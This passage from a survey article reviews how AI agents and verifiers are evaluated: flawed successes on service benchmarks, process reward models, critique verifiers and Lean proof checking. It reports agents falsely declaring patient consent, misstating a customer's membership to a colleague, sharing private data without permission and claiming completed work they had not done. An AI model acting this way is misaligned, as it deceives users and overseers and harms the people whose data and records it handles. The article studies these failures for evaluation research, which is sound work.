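| *Beyond Task Completion* | Airline and shop service | 27% to 78%, depending on the model | Broken rules, false statements, ignored wishes and questions | GPT-5 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Airline, shop and telecom service | 83% | Any broken instruction | GPT-5 mini |
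| Vo and colleagues | Revenue and cost calculations | 92% | Any departure from the expected workflow | Mostly fixed rules, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for some checks |

### Harmless deviations, broken permissions and false statements

A single rate is a poor guide to whether an agent is safe to use, because a tactless remark counts as much as a breach of privacy. *Beyond Task Completion* treats all violations as equally disqualifying and lists this among its limitations.

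Some violations did no damage. One agent in the AgentPex study cancelled two duplicate bookings, as the customer had asked, but broke a rule against subjective comments by telling her that her itinerary "now makes more sense". In 11 instances Claude 3.5 Sonnet did a sum itself when the instructions required a calculator tool. One was $248 + $259 = $507, which is correct. The calculator rule still has a purpose, since the next sum may be wrong, but a company would not want to treat this violation as an emergency. Sharma and colleagues expect that developers who are alerted to every such slip will stop paying attention to serious violations.

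Permission failures are more serious, even when the task turns out well. In seven instances, o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity. In *BABA-Bench*, 82% of permission failures concerned the patient's consent, and the most common kind was exchanging patient information without it.

One case involved a man who wanted a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 asked whether it could contact his primary care office and sign a consent form for that office on his behalf, and he agreed. On the form, it ticked a box stating that he had reviewed when the permission would end and how to revoke it, although it had never raised either point with him. It later booked an assessment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and falsely said that he had signed a consent covering the assessment. Sixteen runs reached every outcome in this case,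 and all of them made the same false declaration on the form.

Runs that broke rules were longer than clean successes, at 80 steps against 56, so the agents do not appear to have been taking shortcuts. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same case, the flawed run was still six steps longer on average. Ignorance of the rules was not the main problem either. In 76% of runs the agent opened a guide that explained when it needed consent, yet permission failures occurred in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs in which it had not opened the guide.

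An agent's false statements can do harm that a check of the database would miss. In one tau-bench task, a customer complained about a delayed flight and claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member. It transferred her to a human colleague, described her in the summary as a Gold member, and asked for an exception. The task required the agent to look up the account and leave the records unchanged, so the run received full marks. But the colleague could easily have relied on the summary and paid her compensation she was not entitled to. In another run, Kimi rebooked a passenger on the correct flight but told him one leg left at 5 p.m., when it left at 11 p.m.

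Agents also make false statements about their own work. In *BABA-Bench*, 233 of the 717 closing reports that clearly claimed the case was complete (32%) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark that requires agents to follow a long company handbook, found that nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook. Many of these statements cited the sections the agent had broken. Agents often carried out a required check and then acted against its result, a failure that would not show up in a log that records only whether the check took place.

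### Mistakes in the grading

Some of the measured faults are false alarms. *Beyond Task Completion* reports a manual review of all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged, which confirmed 124 of them (95%). This suggests that false alarms were uncommon, but the review did not measure missed errors because it excluded the successes that GPT-5 had passed as clean. GPT-5 also judged its own runs along with those of the other two models, and model judges have weaknesses.

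The review also exposed faults in tau-bench. In one task, a simulated customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent correctly refused and offered her a new flight instead. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. The benchmark therefore caused the mismatch between what the agent promised and what it did. It awarded full marks because the records were unchanged, and would have awarded none if the agent had made the booking, which the policy permitted.

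Fixed rules avoid some of these problems, but *BABA-Bench* still uses a language model to translate the agent's requests from ordinary language into operations that the software can check. Vasudevan and colleagues did not measure how accurate these translations were in the runs they graded. They also left out 134 rules of conduct that would have required judging the conversation, so the true share of flawed successes could be higher than 28%.

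### Could the agents have followed the rules?

If a task cannot be completed within the rules, a violation may be due more to the rules than to the agent. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) checked for such tasks by having eight models attempt each of 648 tasks four times. In 86% of the tasks with usable data, at least one run succeeded without making any of the tool calls that the task forbade. Models completed another 35 tasks (5%) only by making a forbidden call, and never completed the remaining 54. Most tasks could therefore be completed within the rules, although on the average task only about a third of the attempts did so.

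Every case in *BABA-Bench* has a permitted route, because the researchers accepted a case only after their software had found one. When they gave Gemini 3.7 Flash such a route, the share of its runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. For Muse Spark 1.2, the share rose from 44.0% to 97.2%. Both models could follow a permitted route but often failed to find one themselves.

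*PolicyGuide* (2026) graded 160 runs on tau²-bench's telecom tasks against a checklist that two of its authors drew up from the company's policy and support manual. The checklist covers points such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it. An ordinary agent got both the result and the procedure right in 17.5% of runs, compared with 56.2% for an agent guided through the whole workflow.

### Orderly runs with wrong results

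The opposite mismatch is also common. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 business tasks such as changing hotel bookings, handling insurance claims and giving staff access to software. Thinkingbox grades a run by comparing the final records with the correct ones, so any sequence of steps that produces the right records can pass.

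Twelve models made 121,680 attempts, of which 79,853 failed. In 85% of the failures, the agent ended the conversation normally. In 81%, it also made at least one tool call meant to change the system, and in 67% (53,697 runs), the final tool response contained no explicit error either. Anyone who relied on these three signs would have mistaken two thirds of the failures for successes. The most common defect was a wrong value in a record, found in 78% of failures. In 43%, the agent made a change it should not have made.

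In one of the insurance tasks, a customer asked for more time to make a $210 payment. The agent confirmed her identity and looked up her history, which showed two payment arrangements in the past twelve months, the most her account type allowed. It should have refused her request, but it granted a third arrangement, closed the ticket and sent her a polite summary, all without a failed tool call.

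The three signs are much weaker than a real step check, so these failures do not show that checking steps is useless. A verifier that compared the new extension with the customer's history and the policy would have caught the mistake. The third sign is also based only on the last tool response. According to Li and colleagues, about 80% of a typical model's failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. Many of the runs that showed no trouble at the end must therefore have had visible trouble earlier.

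Sometimes, though, the steps alone don't show whether the result is right. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored goals, process rules and supporting evidence separately over 1,080 runs. In some runs, the agent's first attempt to change something returned an ambiguous reply. The change had gone through in half of these runs. Agents completed 67 of 180 tasks when it had gone through, but only 14 of 180 when it had not. In 235 of the 310 runs in which an agent received such a reply, it neither successfully checked the state of the system nor successfully retried. A check of the final state would show whether the change had happened, but a record of the agent's calls and the replies to them would not.

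In 477 of the 507 tasks, Thinkingbox's result check does not cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent that made the right change but described it wrongly would still pass.

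## How does one model judge the steps of another?

Several of the studies of flawed successes used a language model to look for faults. Models can check the steps of written mathematical solutions in the same way. Developers can train a process reward model, which scores each step, or instruct a general-purpose model to read the work and report the first mistake.

### From steps to a single score

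The process reward model that Lightman and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2023 set the pattern for most later ones. They first trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on a new line. Splitting solutions into steps is harder when they come from many models, because some write fragments and others pack several inferences into a paragraph. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning in science and logic, used a language model to insert the breaks.

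People labelled each step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct and moves the solution forward, a neutral one is correct but makes no progress, and anything else is negative. The labellers knew the right final answer but didn't see a reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

They stopped at the first negative step because it is hard to say what counts as correct after a mistake, and because stopping early saves labour. Suppose a solution turns 5x = 2(3x − 7) into 5x = 6x − 7, without doubling the 7, and concludes that x = 7. The conclusion follows from the line before it, but that line is wrong, so it is hard to say whether the last step is correct.

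A reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose to label solutions that their current model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In smaller experiments, this method made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as it was with randomly chosen solutions.

One reward model is a version of GPT-4 trained to predict a label at the end of each step in a solution. It reads the solution once and gives each step a probability of being correct.

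Choosing between whole solutions requires a single number for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Another option is to take the lowest step score. The two rules can disagree:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Thirty steps at 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Short | Four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

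The product ranks the short solution higher, despite its doubtful step, while the minimum ranks the long one higher. If the scores are accurate, the product's ranking is right, because the long solution's thirty small risks add up to a 45% chance of at least one mistake, compared with 42% for the short solution. But if the reward model usually gives good steps 0.98 instead of 1, the product penalises the long solution merely for its length.

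Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying step scores creates a slight bias against long solutions, but it made little difference in their tests. When the reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked a right answer for 78.2% of problems using the product of the step scores and 77.6% using the minimum. These figures count neutral steps as correct. When neutral steps were counted as incorrect, the minimum did slightly better.

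### Three sources of labels

Paying people to label steps is expensive, so developers looked for a way to label them automatically. Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, two projects from 2024, used repeated completion, also called Monte Carlo estimation. A model finishes a partial solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how often the model reaches the right answer. This method needs only problems with known answers, but it can take a lot of computation. A ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 completions.

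A third source of labels is a strong language model that judges each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared all three sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They had started with repeated completion, counting a step as correct if at least one of eight completions reached the right answer.

This method can mislabel steps because it measures the chance of success from a given point, not whether the step is correct. A model that continues from the faulty line 5x = 6x − 7 may correct the error and reach the right answer of 14, in which case the line is labeled "correct". A sound first line in a solution to an olympiad problem is labeled "incorrect" if the model cannot finish the problem. The label therefore depends partly on which model completes the solution.

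Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench, a benchmark released in December 2024, to test how well the resulting reward models found mistakes. ProcessBench contains solutions by 12 language models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none, and a verifier has to do the same.

ProcessBench scores verifiers with F1, the harmonic mean 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first mistake and *b* is the share of correct solutions it accepts. F1 is low unless both shares are high, so a verifier that accepted every solution would score zero. One general model accepted 97.3% of correct olympiad solutions but found the first mistake in only 19.5% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 32.5%.

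The table compares reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on different labels. The last column shows how often each model's top-ranked solution out of eight had the right answer.

| Source of labels | Training samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completion (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9% | 64.3% |
| Repeated completion (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1% | 65.9% |
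| A strong model's verdicts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 46.5% | 65.3% |
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | 264,000 | 56.5% | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best results on ProcessBench with the least data. The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because they share the same problems and solutions and differ only in their labels. In that comparison, labels from the strong model's verdicts worked better than labels from repeated completion.

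On school arithmetic, repeated completion gave an F1 of 74.0%, compared with 68.2% for human labels. On one set of olympiad problems, it gave 19.4%, compared with 50.7% for human labels, and the reward model rejected more than half of the correct solutions. One would expect this if the completing model could usually finish an easy problem from a sound step but often failed to finish a hard one.

Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only the solutions in which repeated completion and the strong model located the first mistake at the same step. This removed about 60% of the data, but a reward model trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the strong model's verdicts. Their larger released model, trained on more data, reached 78.3% on ProcessBench.

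The last column of the table gives almost the opposite ranking, although the differences are small. Best-of-eight selection is scored only on whether the final answer is right, and repeated completion estimates the chance of a right answer. A reward model that does well on this test may therefore have learned to judge answers rather than steps. Four existing process reward models gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

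The source of the labels also affects how to combine the scores. When the labels come from repeated completion, each score already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed, so multiplying the scores counts the same risks repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues got better results by using only the last score. For reward models trained on human labels or a strong model's verdicts, the product and the minimum of the scores worked better.

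### Verifiers that write a critique

The reward models described so far produce a number without an explanation. Other reward models write an analysis of each step before giving a verdict, so they can redo a calculation or compare a claim with the original problem. A general-purpose model can do this with suitable instructions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes example instructions for the model to read from the beginning, stop at the first unjustified step, quote it, explain what is wrong and then give a verdict.

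In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to check four things about each step: whether it fits the earlier steps, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it helps solve the problem. The verifier also takes its own verdicts on the earlier steps as input. They trained it first on a stronger model's analyses of solutions with planted errors, then with reinforcement learning on harder cases.

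The verifier put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases when it could not see the later steps, and in 15.7% when it could. Reasoning models often try an idea, find that it fails and change course, and a verifier that sees only the attempt may mistake a useful detour for an error. Later steps do not exist while a model is still writing, so using this verifier to guide a solution in progress means completing each candidate first, which takes more computation.

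The benefit of the critique itself is less clear. On ProcessBench, GenPRM, an earlier critique-writing verifier with 7 billion parameters, scored 74.3%. The Qwen team's model of the same size scored 73.5% without writing a critique. *GPRM* reports 74.3% for a version with 4 billion parameters and 75.8% for one with 14 billion. Both scores are below the 78.3% of the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter model. These verifiers also differ in their training data, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of writing a critique.

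Even a careful reading from top to bottom can identify the wrong step as the error, because a mistake may look plausible until its consequences appear. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step follows from it. When the system finds an inconsistency, it proposes several possible sources, rewrites each one and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

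They compared their system with a method that only checks forwards. With one Qwen model on medical reasoning, their system located the first error in 40% of flawed solutions, compared with 28% for the forward method, but it accepted only 71% of sound solutions, compared with 82%. On school arithmetic with the same model, it located no more errors than the forward method. On chains of sums, both methods were almost perfect on the shortest chains, but on the longest their system scored 57% and the forward method 47%.

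### How well verifiers find mistakes

The trained verifiers score lower on ProcessBench than a general reasoning model. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, scored 87.9% with only an instruction to find the first error. Its score fell from 93.2% on school arithmetic to 82.4% on the hardest group of problems.

Later benchmarks use harder material. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people spent more than 500 hours checking the steps in leading models' answers to recent, open-ended mathematics questions. The Qwen team's large reward model scored 78.3% on ProcessBench but only 37.3% on the same kind of task in Hard2Verify. A good score on ProcessBench is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can check the work of a much stronger model.

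Proofs are especially hard to check because every step needs a sufficient justification. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) reported that frontier models still missed critical errors in advanced proofs. The models that were best at writing proofs were not consistently the best at checking them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that models could easily mistake false proofs for valid ones when the language sounded formal, particularly in unfamiliar fields. The paper's system accepts a step only after justifying it, and re-examines any step it flags before rejecting the proof. The re-examination is meant to reduce false alarms, and the system failed to verify only three of the valid proofs.

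Verifiers do worse outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* tested 22 models on 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Process reward models, most of which had been trained only on mathematics, tended to miss errors, while general-purpose models tended to report errors that were not there. One of the three human annotators disagreed with the other two on about 24% of the solutions that the benchmark kept, even though they could exchange arguments over two rounds.

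Judging agents' actions is similarly difficult. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. One early mistake can make many later steps wrong, and recognising that those steps are wrong is easier than finding the original mistake.

### When a right answer hides a bad step

A verifier can often tell that a solution is wrong by solving the problem itself and comparing the answers. This method fails when a solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues tested process reward models on such cases from ProcessBench, every existing open model identified the error less than half the time. Their own two models identified it 53.9% and 58.1% of the time.

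Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, studied this problem in reasoning models. They took mathematics problems with sound solutions and damaged the reasoning in one of four ways while leaving the right answer in place:

- They removed a fact from the problem, so that the solution relied on information it had not been given.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They deleted an essential step.
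- They replaced the reasoning with a circular argument that merely asserted the answer.

This produced 1,001 flawed solutions. Nine models graded them from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. The instructions explained how to treat gaps, invented facts and illogical order, and included worked examples. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw.

All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also correctly judged at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and at least 97.4% of those with wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. But when a solution reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, OpenAI's o1 detected the flaw only 25.2% of the time, and GPT-5 51.6%. Sun and colleagues call this difference between solving and grading the production-evaluation gap.

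Newer models do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 78.9% of the flaws. Claude Fable 5 had the best result, detecting 83.4%, but it still gave full marks to about one flawed solution in six. Because both models were especially good at spotting missing facts and shuffled steps, Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve this ability.

One of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes was to excuse a missing step. A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem asks for the distance between the stops. The damaged solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that the answer is 25, without mentioning the last 15 miles. DeepSeek-R1 detected the omission but gave full marks, on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

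Sun and colleagues also gave similar tasks to 195 people in the United States. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems and detected 74.5% of the flaws in solutions that reached the right answer, a gap of only about 6 percentage points. They graded solutions faster than they solved problems, while the models wrote more when grading the flawed solutions than when solving.

The comparison is not quite even, because the people worked only on school arithmetic, while the models also received harder problems and graded those less accurately. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still detected a larger share of flaws than the people did. The gap between solving and grading is larger for these two models because they are so much better than the people at solving.

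Some of the flaws are also debatable. A teacher may reasonably accept a solution that skips an obvious subtraction, and people were close to chance on deleted steps too. Full marks were still a mistake, because the instructions asked for strict grading. But a low score on this test may partly reflect a more lenient standard rather than an inability to see the gap.

To find the cause, Sun and colleagues examined the models' visible reasoning, or summaries of it where the developers kept the full text private. On many flawed solutions, the models first solved the problem themselves and then compared answers. They also invented justifications for faulty steps, but almost never when the answer was wrong. Another language model classified these texts, and its classifications matched human ones in about three quarters of a sample.

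The researchers then took flawed solutions that each of four open models had accepted, and replaced the model's internal representation of the right answer with that of an answer one higher. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts, depending on the model. The result confirms that the answer strongly influences the verdict, but it is not conclusive evidence of bias, because a fair grader who had overlooked a missing step would also reject the solution on seeing a wrong answer.

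*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different experiment, in which ten models wrote deliberately flawed explanations and then judged them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the models' verdicts and their instructions was 0.79 when the answer was also wrong, but only 0.58 when it was right.

Models trained to judge steps still miss many flaws hidden behind right answers. Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models and one other judging model, which detected between 41.6% and 67.8% of these flaws. For deleted steps, the range was 18% to 49%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a reward model may check whether a step is valid in itself without noticing that something before it is missing. They also suggest that labelling steps by repeated completion may contribute, since a strong model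 can fill a gap and reach the right answer, which gives the faulty step a good label.

### The evidence a verifier sees

A written solution contains everything the verifier needs apart from general knowledge, but Mohammadi's experiment showed that an agent's reply does not. To judge an agent's work, a verifier may also need the trajectory, the final state of the files and accounts, or both.

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters using 100 runs in which an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8 handled requests such as checking someone's subscriptions. People had judged the runs against 2,586 criteria and found about 30% of the criteria unmet. Some criteria concerned the result, and 411 concerned the process, such as whether the agent checked the right account before reporting a total.

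The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the verifier's "unmet" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unmet criteria it finds). This differs from the F1 score in ProcessBench. A verifier that called every criterion unmet would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.30, giving an F1 of about 0.46.

The table shows five verifiers, all using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them could read the agent's final response.

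| Verifier | Other evidence available | F1, all criteria | F1, process criteria | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | 0.96 | 0.97 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 0.90 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 0.92 | 0.88 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 0.77 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trajectory | 0.52 | 0.82 | $235 |

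Sanayei and colleagues tested Autorubric, which judged from the response alone, with eight models, and it never exceeded 0.70 with any of them. Removing their own system Sauron's access to the trajectory lowered its F1 by 0.15 on a smaller set of criteria, the largest effect of any change they tested.

Gandalf did surprisingly well on process criteria without access to the process. Some actions leave traces in the final state, and the agent's account of its own work is often true. A verifier can therefore score well by accepting the agent's account, but this approach fails when the account is wrong.

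Sanayei and colleagues tested this with 637 pairs of runs. One run in each pair was clean, and the other had a planted fault, such as an invented claim or a change that silently failed. Without the trajectory, Gandalf flagged 52% of the faulty runs and 43% of the clean ones, while Autorubric flagged clean runs more often (68%) than faulty ones (51%). With the trajectory, Gandalf flagged 74% of the faulty runs and 7% of the clean ones, and Autorubric flagged 84% and 13%. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones.

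A verifier with access to the evidence still has to find the relevant records and compare them. Agent-as-a-Judge had access to both the state and the trajectory but scored the lowest F1 in the table. Even with the trajectory, Gandalf did worse than chance when the agent's claims conflicted with the final state.

Sauron divides the judging among several parts. In one example, an agent had to update a report on a user's spending. An investigator, which is a language model with search tools, found an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent had retrieved. The system marked the criterion as unmet only after a separate verifier had gone back to the sources and confirmed that each contained the figure. Because the investigator retrieves short extracts, Sauron costs about a third as much as a version that reads the whole trajectory, and its F1 is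 only 0.01 lower.

Sauron's judgments differed from the human judgments on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. In 48 of these cases, it applied the criterion more strictly than the people did, and in only three did the judgments differ on what the evidence showed. Once a verifier can find the evidence, many of its remaining mistakes may come from unclear specifications.

Sauron did less well at finding the exact source of real errors. It was tested on TRAIL, a benchmark of recorded agent runs in which people have marked the errors, and was given only the trajectories. In research tasks, it found 73% of the marked locations and identified both the location and the type of 44% of the marked errors. In software tasks, these figures were 43% and 10%.

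## Which steps can be checked without relying on a model's judgement?

Ordinary software can check some steps by applying fixed rules. It can test whether a line of a proof follows from earlier lines, whether a sum is right, whether a program passes its tests, and whether a figure appears in the document that an answer cites. Unlike a trained verifier or a model judge, such software is not affected by confident wording. But someone still has to specify what it should check, and if a model writes the specification, the check depends on the model's judgement again.

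### A proof checker at work

A proof checker is a program that takes a proof written in a formal language and tests every inference. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, includes one. Consider this argument:

1. Every multiple of 4 is even.
2. 12 is a multiple of 4.
3. Therefore 12 is even.

Suppose Lean has already accepted the first two lines and stored them as h1 and h2. The proof of line 3 is then the expression `h1 12 h2`, which applies line 1 to the number 12 and supplies line 2 as proof that 12 is a multiple of 4. A small trusted program called the kernel works out what this expression proves. Line 1 turns a proof that a number is a multiple of 4 into a proof that it is even, so the expression proves that 12 is even. This matches line 3, so the kernel accepts the proof.

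If line 3 were "Therefore 14 is even", the kernel would reject the same expression because line 2 is about 12, even though 14 is even. Model judges often overlook a bad step when the answer is right, but the kernel cannot take the answer into account.

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician, a language model or a random search produced it, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof. However, Lean requires every step, including the trivial ones that mathematicians leave out.

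### Proofs of millions of lines

Until recently, writing out every step was too slow for most major theorems. In August 2026, AI agents did it for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him about a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof in Lean in 11 days. The Lean version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

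Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally set priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents usually checked whether an intermediate statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones this way. These checks relied on a model's judgement, but their purpose was to save effort. If the agents had missed a false statement, they would have wasted time looking for a proof that did not exist.

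In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

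The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial error was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, notes that the theorem is true but the proof human mathematicians had published was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, proved the theorem another way. Testing the theorem on examples could not have revealed the flaw in the proof, because the theorem is true.

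Proofs as large as the Fermat proof are hard to recheck, even by computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician who inspected that proof for Anthropic says he ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### When the checker is wrong

A mistake in the kernel could let a false proof through. This happened in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture says that if you halve a number when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep repeating this, you always reach 1.

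In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. His team pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, which had a different bug in a different place.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that independent checkers add little. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compared relying on them to towing a spare car that doesn't work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search using a specialised AI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can help when its bugs differ from the first one's,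 but because the mistakes came from a deliberate search, it doesn't show that independent checkers have caught errors in many real proofs.

Lean has since added four more kernels that users can run on the same proof, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that its rules for accepting proofs are consistent. That proof relies on Lean's official kernel and on the consistency of set theory, and a bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still cause errors. A translation into another programming language, Rust, reduces this last risk. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. He also says that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked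 it to.

Even when a proof checker's kernel is sound, a proof it accepts can rest on a false assumption. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct. The proof used a feature that accepts the result of compiled code without checking it. The compiled code for extracting part of a text didn't match Lean's own definition of that operation, which created a contradiction from which anything could be proved. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and the list for this one included an assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only those three.

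### When the statement is wrong

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, the Xena Project gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

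Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader told that such a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did. Leaving out the code is also risky, and a sign error led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had none.

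The risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line. A program also confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which human experts check. The classification's statement is harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Xena reported in November not having met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that they are correct is that the proof succeeded. If a definition had left out a simple group, the list would have been incomplete and the theorem false. But a definition that was slightly too broad might not have stopped the proof.

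Errors in the intermediate statements matter much less when the aim is to prove the final theorem than when it is to check someone else's reasoning, which requires every line to keep its original meaning. A badly written intermediate statement either has no proof or is a different true statement, and the kernel still checks whether the whole chain proves the theorem.

### Translating informal reasoning

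*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check the reasoning that language models write in ordinary language. It splits a solution into steps, and GPT-4o translates each step into a formal statement, with the previous step as the premise and the new step as the goal. A second model then searches for a proof, which Lean checks.

For the earlier slip from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 7, for example, Safe would try to prove that the second equation follows from the first. The proof should fail, because the first equation holds only when x = 14, and at that value the two sides of the second are 70 and 77.

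Each step ends in one of four states:

- The step needs no check, for example because it only repeats or summarises something.
- The system cannot translate the step into Lean.
- It translates the step and proves it.
- It translates the step but finds no proof.

A step may be correct even if no proof is found, because the translation may be faulty or the proving model may have stopped too soon. Liu and colleagues found that existing proving models could prove more than 80% of such statements within a limited number of attempts. They also released 30,809 formal statements for testing these models. Lean handles algebra and number theory well, but steps in geometry and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, can be hard to express in it.

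A successful proof can also mislead if the translation is easier to prove than the original step, because the kernel has then checked a true statement that the solution doesn't rely on.

Because each of the four states is unreliable on its own, Safe feeds the whole sequence to a small neural network that gives the solution a score between 0 and 1, then combines this with the score from a process reward model. Liu and colleagues report a significant improvement when they used the combined score to choose among five solutions to school and college problems. The combined score is still a learned estimate, although Lean has checked some of the evidence for it. Readers can inspect the successful proofs themselves.

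### Recomputing sums and tracing figures

A program can check arithmetic by redoing the calculation, with no need for a proof search. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) combined this with source checks on 1,000 questions about financial reports. Their system requires the model to submit its calculation along with its answer. A checker without access to the correct answer then confirms that the cited evidence exists, that the numbers come from it and that the calculation produces the stated answer. It also compares the units, the scale (such as thousands or millions), the company and the period.

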